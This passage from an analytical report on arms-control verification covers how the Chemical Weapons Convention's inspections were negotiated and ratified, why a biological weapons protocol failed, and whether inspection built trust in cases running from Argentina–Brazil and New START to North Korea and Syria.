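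The five-day limit emerged from negotiations during which the United States changed its mind, much as it did over the INF Treaty. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that called for very intrusive inspections at short notice, and many people assumed he expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections anywhere. American officials then had to consider the prospect of Soviet citizens inspecting secret American sites, and in 1991 the United States and some of its allies proposed a much weaker version. Britain had meanwhile run practice inspections on its own military bases to learn how much a host could conceal while still answering the inspectors' questions. Those exercises largely gave rise to managed access, which negotiators used to preserve inspectors' right to go to any site while letting the host limit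 what they saw there.

### Why governments agreed

Iraq used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iranian troops from 1983, and UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks in 1984. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed up to 5,000 people. The Geneva Protocol had banned using chemical weapons but not possessing them. The war showed governments that a medium-sized country could build a chemical arsenal within a few years, mostly with equipment and ingredients from Western companies.

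The end of the Cold War made a treaty possible. The Soviet Union first admitted that it owned chemical weapons in 1987. That autumn it invited foreign diplomats to look at some of them, and in 1990 it agreed with the United States that both would stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The United States still wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. President Bush dropped that demand after the 1991 Gulf War.

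It also helped that the superpowers no longer valued chemical weapons much. Gas works poorly against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and the wind can blow it back at the people who released it. In 1985, years before there was a treaty, Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its ageing stockpile. This probably mattered as much as the shock of Halabja, because the United States was mainly asking other countries to give up something it was already scrapping.

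### Why industry helped

Chemical companies had more to fear from inspection than armies did, because inspectors would visit their plants every year. Yet the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, spent more than a decade helping to write the rules. In 1989 the Australian government brought together officials and companies from dozens of countries in Canberra, where industry representatives publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons. DESNZ (2016), the department that now carries out the Convention in the United Kingdom, also mentions intensive consultations with the country's chemical industry before the treaty took effect.

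Chemical companies supported an inspection treaty partly to protect their reputations. A leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and reporters were tracing Iraq's chemical weapons back to suppliers in Europe and the United States. Companies also faced a growing number of differing national export controls after 1985, and a treaty offered one set of rules for all competitors.

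The companies worried mainly about trade secrets. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen countries tested this concern by holding trial inspections at working plants, including one in West Virginia in 1989. Teams tried to confirm what a plant was making while the company tried to protect its methods. The trials suggested that inspectors could learn most of what they needed from equipment, records and a few samples, as long as they and the company agreed beforehand on what was confidential. The companies had volunteered, so they were probably more cooperative than average. But the trials shifted the debate from whether inspection would expose secrets to which documents an inspector could copy, and the negotiators put many of the answers in a separate annex on confidentiality.

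The treaty also penalized states that stayed outside it. Members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after the treaty took effect, and could sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a written guarantee about the final use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable penalty. The trade limits can't explain why companies supported a ban in the 1980s, but the limits became very useful to the treaty's supporters when it reached the US Senate.

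### The Senate fight of 1997

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate. In September 1996, supporters gave up on a vote after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. The Senate then faced a deadline, because the Convention would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States.

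Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition, and several former defence secretaries supported him. They argued, with good reason, that violations would be hard to detect. James Woolsey, then CIA director, had told senators in 1994 that American intelligence could not be highly confident of catching violations, especially small ones. The opponents added that Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not signed, that foreign inspectors would carry off American trade secrets, and that searching a private company without a warrant was unconstitutional. They also disliked two articles that promised members help with chemical defences and freer trade in chemicals, which they feared Iran might exploit.

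The treaty's supporters, who included senior retired generals, mostly conceded that it could not catch every cheat. But they argued that the United States was destroying its weapons anyway and would face the same hidden programmes without a treaty, with fewer ways to investigate them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's biggest association, lobbied for the treaty and estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. Its support made it hard for opponents to speak for industry.

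The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour. Negotiators had already helped with the constitutional question by writing rules for challenge inspections that let a host state take account of its own laws on searches and property.

The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the treaty in 1997. One forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States for analysis. A law that Congress passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives no member that right. American companies did not receive their first routine inspections until 2000, and countries whose plants had been open to inspectors since 1997 complained. The exceptions probably secured some votes, but they also gave every other government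 an example to follow if it wanted to refuse an inspector's request.

### What the inspectors have achieved

The OPCW has been most successful with the weapons that countries declared. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, more than 90% of which belonged to Russia and the United States. OPCW staff monitored the destruction, which took much longer than the ten years the treaty allowed. It ended on 7 July 2023, according to India's National Authority CWC, when workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American rocket filled with sarin. The OPCW has certified that governments destroyed 74 former weapons factories and converted another 23 to peaceful work.

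The inspectors could confirm only what governments had told them about. In May 2026, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reported the discovery of dozens of munitions that Syria had never declared.

Industry inspections have become routine. The OPCW completed its 3,000th in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015), and had probably passed 4,000 well before the end of 2024. It is hard to know how much these inspections have prevented. They have not exposed a secret weapons programme in a commercial plant, perhaps because there were none, or because anyone running one knew which plants to avoid. But they have shown that thousands of companies can admit foreign inspectors without the damage to trade secrets that Helms and his allies predicted.

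No government had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, despite many accusations. In 2018 the American ambassador told OPCW members that Iran had concealed a plant for filling aerial bombs, according to *US Ambassador* (2018), a Reuters story in The Algemeiner. The United States did not request an inspection. More than seven years later, FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memorandum from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, still had to rely on American and Israeli government assessments. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

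A government has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It would have to reveal some of what it knows, and the suspect might learn how it found out. If the inspectors found nothing, the suspect could claim that they had cleared it. The suspect might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive bases. Governments also have milder options, including asking formal questions and arranging visits at the host's invitation. In 2024 Ukraine asked the OPCW for help after an incident with a toxic chemical, and two laboratories identified the riot-control agent CS in samples Ukraine had collected.

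The OPCW still trains its staff for challenge inspections, and a government planning a secret factory can't be sure that no one will demand an inspection. The right to request one may therefore deter some cheating without being used. But the deterrent weakens each time a government makes a serious accusation and doesn't request an inspection. Nobody knows whether a host would open a military base within 108 hours.

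### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. A member that suspects another of violating the ban can call a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Since 1987 members have promised to exchange information every year, including on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but in a typical year many send nothing.

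Negotiators left inspections out of the ban on biological weapons partly because they thought the weapons were of little use. President Richard Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, after advisers told him that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable and that nuclear weapons already deterred attack. Britain and the United States doubted that anyone could verify a ban and were willing to accept one without inspections. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Chemical weapons seemed more useful in battle, so governments insisted on keeping them until there was a treaty with proper checks, which took another twenty years.

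The Soviet Union signed the biological treaty and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

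*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the Soviet programme as a case of what can go wrong when a treaty relies on self-reporting. That seems right, but inspectors might still not have caught the Soviet Union. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, such as a chamber for testing explosives with germs, and left convinced that the programme was offensive, but their hosts offered an innocent explanation for nearly everything. The visitors also knew where to go because Pasechnik had told them. Without him, inspectors might have had a list of drug institutes and no reason to choose these four.

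### The failed protocol

After the Soviet programme came to light, members of the biological weapons treaty tried to add the missing checks. A group of experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that none would be enough alone, but that some combinations might be useful. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995 and went slowly. In March 1997 the negotiators, known as the Ad Hoc Group, had 38 new working papers to consider and were still discussing how to structure the agreement (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997).

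By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine and production plants. Small teams would briefly visit some of these sites, chosen at random, with two weeks' notice, and the host would decide how much they saw. A member could also request an investigation of a suspicious site, but a majority of the new organisation's executive council would have to approve it. Under the chemical treaty, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects.

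On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft and that no changes to the text would fix it. He gave these reasons:

- The visits would not catch a determined violator, because so many legitimate sites have the equipment to make biological weapons.
- The visits could expose American work on defences against biological attack.
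- Companies could lose confidential information.
- Other countries might use the agreement to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment.

The same visits can be both too weak and too intrusive, though critics thought these objections inconsistent. A visitor to a drug company can learn something valuable about its manufacturing but nothing about a secret laboratory in another city. The complaint about weakness was less fair, since American negotiators had spent years pressing for narrower visits. European allies were ready to accept the draft, but China, Iran and Pakistan, among others, still had serious objections, so it might have failed even with American support. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

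The drug industry had opposed routine visits from the beginning. In 1994, Russian officials had toured two Pfizer plants in the United States under an agreement that followed the Soviet revelations. One of them, in Indiana, had been built by the US Army during the Second World War to make biological weapons, and the Russians treated it as evidence of a continuing programme. Companies concluded that a visit could damage their reputation even if they had nothing to hide.

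### Which explanation fits best?

Biology is harder to inspect, partly because small amounts are dangerous. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent for a major attack, so chemical inspectors can ignore anything below their thresholds, but a few kilograms of well-prepared anthrax could kill a great many people. Living agents also multiply. If bacteria double every hour, one gram becomes about a tonne in 20 hours, given enough tanks and nutrients. The kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors do therefore wouldn't work, because an inspector could find every vial as declared and still learn little about how much the country could have a week later.

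Vaccine makers and weapons makers also use the same equipment. Both grow microbes in fermenters, which they can sterilise with steam between batches. In 1999 and 2000 the Pentagon tested how easily someone could build a small germ factory from parts sold on the open market. Its team built one in the Nevada desert for about $1.6 million without attracting attention.

These problems explain only part of the difference. Civilian and military work are hard to tell apart in chemistry too, since a pesticide plant can resemble a nerve-agent plant. The Senate approved the chemical treaty despite Woolsey's warning about small violations. Biology can also be inspected. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and that about 17 tonnes were missing. This helped force Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had made biological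 weapons, a month before Saddam's son-in-law defected and the full scale became known. The inspectors had powers over a defeated country that no sovereign state would grant voluntarily, but they used suppliers' paperwork to get the first admission.

Commercial secrets probably mattered more. A chemical company can let inspectors test a sample for nerve agents because the sample doesn't help anyone copy its factory. A biotechnology company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, and a visitor who left with a few living cells could grow more of it. Several European governments held practice visits at biological plants in the 1990s and reported that hosts could protect their secrets. If they were right, the problem could be solved, at least for visits without sampling. Earlier trial inspections had helped to convince chemical companies, but the United States never ran a programme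 of them that convinced its drug industry.

Biodefence secrets may have been the biggest obstacle for the US government itself. In September 2001, six weeks after the American rejection, the *New York Times* revealed the Nevada project and two others. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. The United States had left all three out of its yearly declarations. Officials described them as defensive, and they may well have been, but an inspector would have had trouble confirming that. The trade-off between transparency and security is unusually severe here because the secret work a government wants to protect looks almost exactly like a violation.

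Governments also had less to gain from the biological protocol than from the chemical treaty. The chemical treaty imposed a new ban and gave inspectors 72,000 tonnes of weapons to monitor, and countries that stayed out risked losing exports. The biological ban was already in force, so a country that rejected the protocol still benefited from other countries' promises, and it faced no trade penalty. American chemical companies could say in 1997 that staying out of the treaty would cost them money, while drug companies in 2001 had good reason to prefer no agreement.

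The change of president also mattered, because the Bush administration was sceptical of several arms control treaties that the Clinton administration had supported. But the Clinton administration had never settled its own disputes over the protocol, and even a more enthusiastic White House would have faced a hostile industry and a biodefence programme that it didn't want to show inspectors. On balance, technical difficulty explains why biological inspections would have been weaker than chemical ones, but secrecy and the lack of any penalty for refusing better explain why the United States would not accept even weak inspections.

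Opinions differ on how much harm the lack of inspectors has done. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) says that Russia and North Korea have active biological weapons programmes. Both governments deny it, and no international body can check. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many experts feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. Nixon's advisers would have attributed the limited spread partly to the weapons themselves, which are hard to control and which few armies have wanted.

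### The talks in late 2026

For two decades after 2001, members of the biological treaty held no negotiations on verification. In 2021 the United States suggested forming a group to look at ways to improve "assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events (2022). The 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its mandate, reproduced in the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025), includes "possible legally-binding measures".

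At the United Nations in September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly promised an international effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Little has come of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025 at which American officials listed ways AI could help with paperwork, screen DNA orders and spot outbreaks, but did not explain how it would verify anything. An AI system could look for suspicious patterns in shipments or scientific papers, but it would not get anyone into a closed laboratory.

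By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, the working group had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the draft report and on almost all the points that a future discussion of verification would cover. The diplomat leading that part of the talks explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the proposed wording borrowed from the treaty's first article to avoid telling experts too precisely what to discuss. Members found it harder to agree on whether any eventual checks could be "legally binding", and the United States raised doubts about that phrase. India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the report at earlier sessions.

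The tenth and last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that this leaves five days of negotiation before the report goes to a review conference in 2027. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but warned that the process "risks imploding" if members fail to agree. If they do agree, the result on verification will be another working group, open to all members, to discuss possible checks.

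## Does inspection build trust between rivals?

People make three claims about inspection and trust, often without separating them. The first is that inspection replaces trust, because a government that can check on its rival doesn't have to take the rival's word. The second is that inspection creates trust, because years of visits without unpleasant surprises persuade each side that the other intends to keep its promises. The third is that inspection is possible only once some trust exists. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* comes close to the third, describing arms control agreements as dependent on mutual trust that verification then reinforces.

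Trust here means expecting a rival to keep an agreement even when nobody can check. The claims can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection replaces trust | Hostile governments agree to inspections, and confidence falls when the visits stop | Governments with good access still plan for the worst |
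| Inspection creates trust | Rivals accept closer inspection over time, and stay confident if the visits stop | Relations collapse despite years of clean inspections |
| Inspection requires trust | Relations improve before the first visit | Governments admit inspectors while relations are still bad |

Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that working towards restraint can improve relations, which makes more restraint possible. He is replying to Cold War critics who joked that arms control was available only when relations were so good that nobody needed it. If Perkovich is right, most cases will fit more than one row of the table.

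### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil both had military governments and nuclear programmes that could have led to a bomb. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Argentina called "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. They were also arguing about the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building upstream of Argentina on the Paraná River. The three countries settled that dispute in October 1979, and seven months later the Argentine and Brazilian presidents signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.

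In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium at a plant in Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Its president told Brazil's president before telling the public, and Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice of its own enrichment success in 1987. By then both countries had civilian presidents. José Sarney of Brazil toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited Brazil's enrichment centre at Aramar the following April.

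These visits showed that each leader was willing to open a plant his armed forces had kept secret, but they proved very little about compliance, because a president on a guided tour can't measure anything. In November 1990 the two governments agreed on a common accounting system for all their nuclear material, and in July 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. That December the two governments also agreed to admit the IAEA. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

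The order of events favours the claim that inspection requires trust, since the river settlement came almost 12 years before the joint inspectorate. The new relationship also survived a Brazilian newspaper's report in August 1986 that the military had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. Sarney's trip to Pilcaniyeu still went ahead the next year.

Inspection may then have created more trust. Each step led to closer access, and both countries eventually joined a treaty they had rejected for more than two decades. But both had also become democracies, needed foreign money and technology, and were building a common market. It was probably also an easy case, because neither government seems to have been convinced that the other was close to a bomb, and national prestige drove much of the work on both sides.

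### Measuring each other's explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, partly because American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. They estimated the size of each test from its seismic waves, which travel better through the rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than through the rock in Nevada. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger than an American one of the same size, and experts disagreed about how much to correct for this.

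The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests up close with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The bomb's shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers calculate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which could be placed much farther from its weapons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments tried both methods on one explosion in each country. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. This gave both sides explosions of known size to check their seismic estimates against. The results supported the scientists who had said the United States was overestimating the size of Soviet tests. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new rules that allowed on-site measurement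 of the largest tests, and that September the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

The 1988 experiment is good evidence that inspection can replace trust, because neither side had to believe the other's figures. But it needed political permission, which came only after relations had improved and the two countries had signed the INF Treaty. It is less clear whether the experiment created trust. Some of the weapons scientists who met in 1988 worked together in the 1990s to secure Russia's nuclear material, but American funding and the collapse of the Soviet Union made much of that work possible. The new measurement rules had little chance to build confidence, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before they took effect.

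### Twenty years of practice before a treaty

Seismologists from rival countries had been cooperating for much longer, even when relations were poor. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect nuclear tests by pooling seismic data. American and Soviet scientists both took part. Governments did not let the group negotiate a ban or judge whether its system would be good enough to verify one.

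The group kept meeting after talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on a complete test ban broke down in 1980. It ran three worldwide trials:

- In 1984, stations sent in basic measurements, such as when each signal arrived and how strong it was, over the network that weather services use.
- In 1991, they exchanged full recordings of the signals.
- From January 1995, they sent data continuously to an experimental centre near Washington.

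Governments negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 based the seismic part of its monitoring network largely on the group's design.

Such preparation clearly needs very little trust, since it went on during the early 1980s, among the tensest years of the Cold War. However, the scientists were mostly exchanging earthquake data, which revealed few secrets, and no government had to open a test site to inspectors. By 1991 the scientists had much of a workable system, but there could be no treaty until governments wanted to stop testing.

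The group probably built trust among its own members, though the evidence is mostly their recollections. It did not convince people who already distrusted a test ban. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that it would do little to restrain other countries because verification was too difficult, and the Senate voted it down.

### Do states comply because others do?

All of these examples ended fairly well, so they are a poor sample. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides more data, although its inspectors are international officials rather than representatives of a rival state.

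A good compliance record does not prove that a treaty changed anything. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly keep their agreements, but argued that they often sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. For example, if every landlocked country promised not to build aircraft carriers, they would all comply, but the promise would change nothing. A better test is how much a treaty changes what states would otherwise have done. When a treaty demands a lot, states are more tempted to cheat, so enforcement matters more.

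Studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a serious problem because researchers can't easily tell which members wanted a bomb when they joined. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that some states had no interest in one, while others wanted one but joined reluctantly under pressure. In some countries, new leaders later regretted joining. All of these governments have a reason to say they never wanted a bomb. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that treaty membership was associated with less pursuit or acquisition of nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

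In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this by estimating how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, then matching members with otherwise similar non-members. They found that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. A hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

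But a hidden difference is likely, because governments that want a bomb try to conceal it. Matching can correct only for what researchers can observe. Some of the sixfold gap probably reflects which states chose to join, though nobody knows how much.

Kaplow proposes in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that many states keep their promises only as long as they expect enough others to keep theirs. In 1962, the UN Secretary-General asked governments when they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said they would only if their neighbours did too.

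Kaplow tested this on members of the treaty from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. For each year, he counted the members with a nuclear weapons programme and subtracted the count from three years earlier. He then used a regression to see whether this change predicted which countries had weapons programmes, after allowing for factors such as wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed rivals and alliances. In his fullest version of the test, the odds that a member had a programme were nearly double when the three-year change was higher by one country.

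This made little practical difference for most members, because their risk was already tiny. But for a country that resembled past violators, a change from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one raised the probability of a weapons programme by about 25 percentage points.

Inspection seemed to strengthen the effect. Other states' violations made no significant difference when fewer than about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections, but the effect could be large when more had. Kaplow's explanation is that a lack of known violations gives little reassurance unless inspectors are looking for them. Inspection can therefore also damage confidence when it finds violations. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park argue that people who cite North Korea's bomb as proof of the treaty's failure overlook the treaty's role in detection.

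Kaplow's trend seems to include the country being studied, so a government that starts a weapons programme worsens the trend by doing so. He also ran a version that counted only violations outside the country's own region, which avoids this problem, and the result held. The evidence about inspection is weaker. He measures inspection by the share of all members under full inspection, which is the same for every country in a given year. Its effect is therefore hard to separate from everything else that changed over those decades, including the end of the Cold War. Also, only nine members had a weapons programme at any point in the period.

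The study partly answers Downs and his colleagues. If the treaty had merely attracted states with no interest in the bomb, its members should not have reacted to each other's violations. Kaplow found that they did react, and more strongly than non-members. Members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons when violations were falling, and more than 25 points more likely when violations were rising. In his later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow finds the same logic in Japan's debates about whether to build a bomb. A Japanese defence study of 1994–95, for example, counted damage to the treaty among the drawbacks of building one.

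Confidence in a treaty with nearly 200 members is different from trust between two rivals. A single violation barely changes the large treaty's overall record of compliance, but it can end an agreement between two rivals.

### New START

New START was the most thorough recent attempt at inspection between rivals. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, while relations were fairly good, and agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads each. They exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

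In *Deter and Downsize* (2017), Anderson and McDonald say that Cold War negotiators designed verification for rivals that did not trust each other. They also think experience made closer inspection acceptable. Earlier treaties assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, so inspectors did not have to count the actual warheads. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a particular missile, though the warheads stayed covered. Anderson and McDonald doubt that either side would have accepted this during the Cold War. The United States and Russia may have come to trust the procedure, and their own ability to hide sensitive details, more than they trusted each other.

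American and Russian inspections under New START continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even while each country accused the other of breaking the INF Treaty. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they stopped because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors away. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

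Both governments said they would stay within the limits. In January 2025 the US State Department told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but that it could not verify this. So the limits seem to have roughly held for some time without inspections. This could reflect leftover trust, but both sides could still monitor each other by satellite, and exceeding the limits would have cost money and invited the other side to do the same.

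Inspectors can tell a government what its rival has today, but not whether the rival will still want the agreement in ten years. Even good compliance doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. Perkovich notes that the United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 missile defence treaty, which had no inspections, although Russia was complying with it.

### What has replaced the inspections

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States and Russia had already used the one extension it allowed. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. Exactly six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как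 американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source saying there was no dialogue at all. The United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, complained that the United States was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). His government has an interest in blaming Washington, but inspections could help settle this kind of suspicion. Panda and McKeon argue that verification is meant partly to keep governments from planning for the worst case. A Russian planner who can't count American warheads has to think about how many each missile could carry.

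On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first, which may make negotiation slightly easier. But AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has a little over 600 warheads while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits.

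Nothing has replaced New START's inspections, and the trust they created, if any, was not enough to bring them back. But the war in Ukraine would have damaged relations with or without inspectors, so this case doesn't show that inspection never creates lasting trust. Argentina and Brazil are a more encouraging case, but they still inspect each other, so nobody knows how long their confidence would last if they stopped.

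## What happens when a state cheats or shuts inspectors out?

Russia's refusal to admit American inspectors in 2022 revealed little about its intentions, because New START allowed both countries to have nuclear weapons. The same refusal is far more suspicious from a state that has promised not to have them, as North Korea, Syria and Iran all did. In each of those three cases, inspectors noticed that something was wrong, and other governments had to decide how to respond.

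### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, once in 1990.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing building, and laboratories worked out how long ago the plutonium they found had been separated. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after two years about 10. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Inspectors could not tell from them how much plutonium North Korea had left out of its declaration, which might have been grams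 or kilograms.

Waste from the plant could have helped settle that. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to have buried or disguised waste stores, and in February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

The Agency's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors select and measure them, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence about its past plutonium production.

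The United States considered bombing Yongbyon, then negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, with inspectors monitoring the freeze, in return for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal postponed inspection of the waste sites until the new reactors were well under way, and nobody ever finished them.

The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the Agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The treaty's members have never agreed whether this was valid. The Board reported the case to the Security Council again, but the Council did not impose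 sanctions over the nuclear programme until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. By 2025 outside experts thought North Korea had around 50 warheads.

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years and abandoned two much larger reactors it had been building. The CIA estimated in 2002 that those two could have produced about 275 kg of plutonium a year, enough for more than 30 bombs. The agreement still looks like a failure if the aim was to keep North Korea from ever having a bomb. Inspectors could confirm the freeze because it covered a few buildings they already knew about, but they could not find centrifuges elsewhere.

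### Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia helped arrange an alternative in which Bashar al-Assad's government would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of the declared stock out of the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that all of it had been destroyed.

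Inspectors doubted early on that Syria's declaration was complete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to question Syrian officials, who amended the declaration many times over the following decade but never explained all the gaps. For example, inspectors found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had not declared any.

The attacks also continued. Syrian forces dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, on several towns. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators found that its impurities matched those in samples from the stock Syria had handed over. They could make this comparison only because inspectors had taken the samples under the 2013 agreement.

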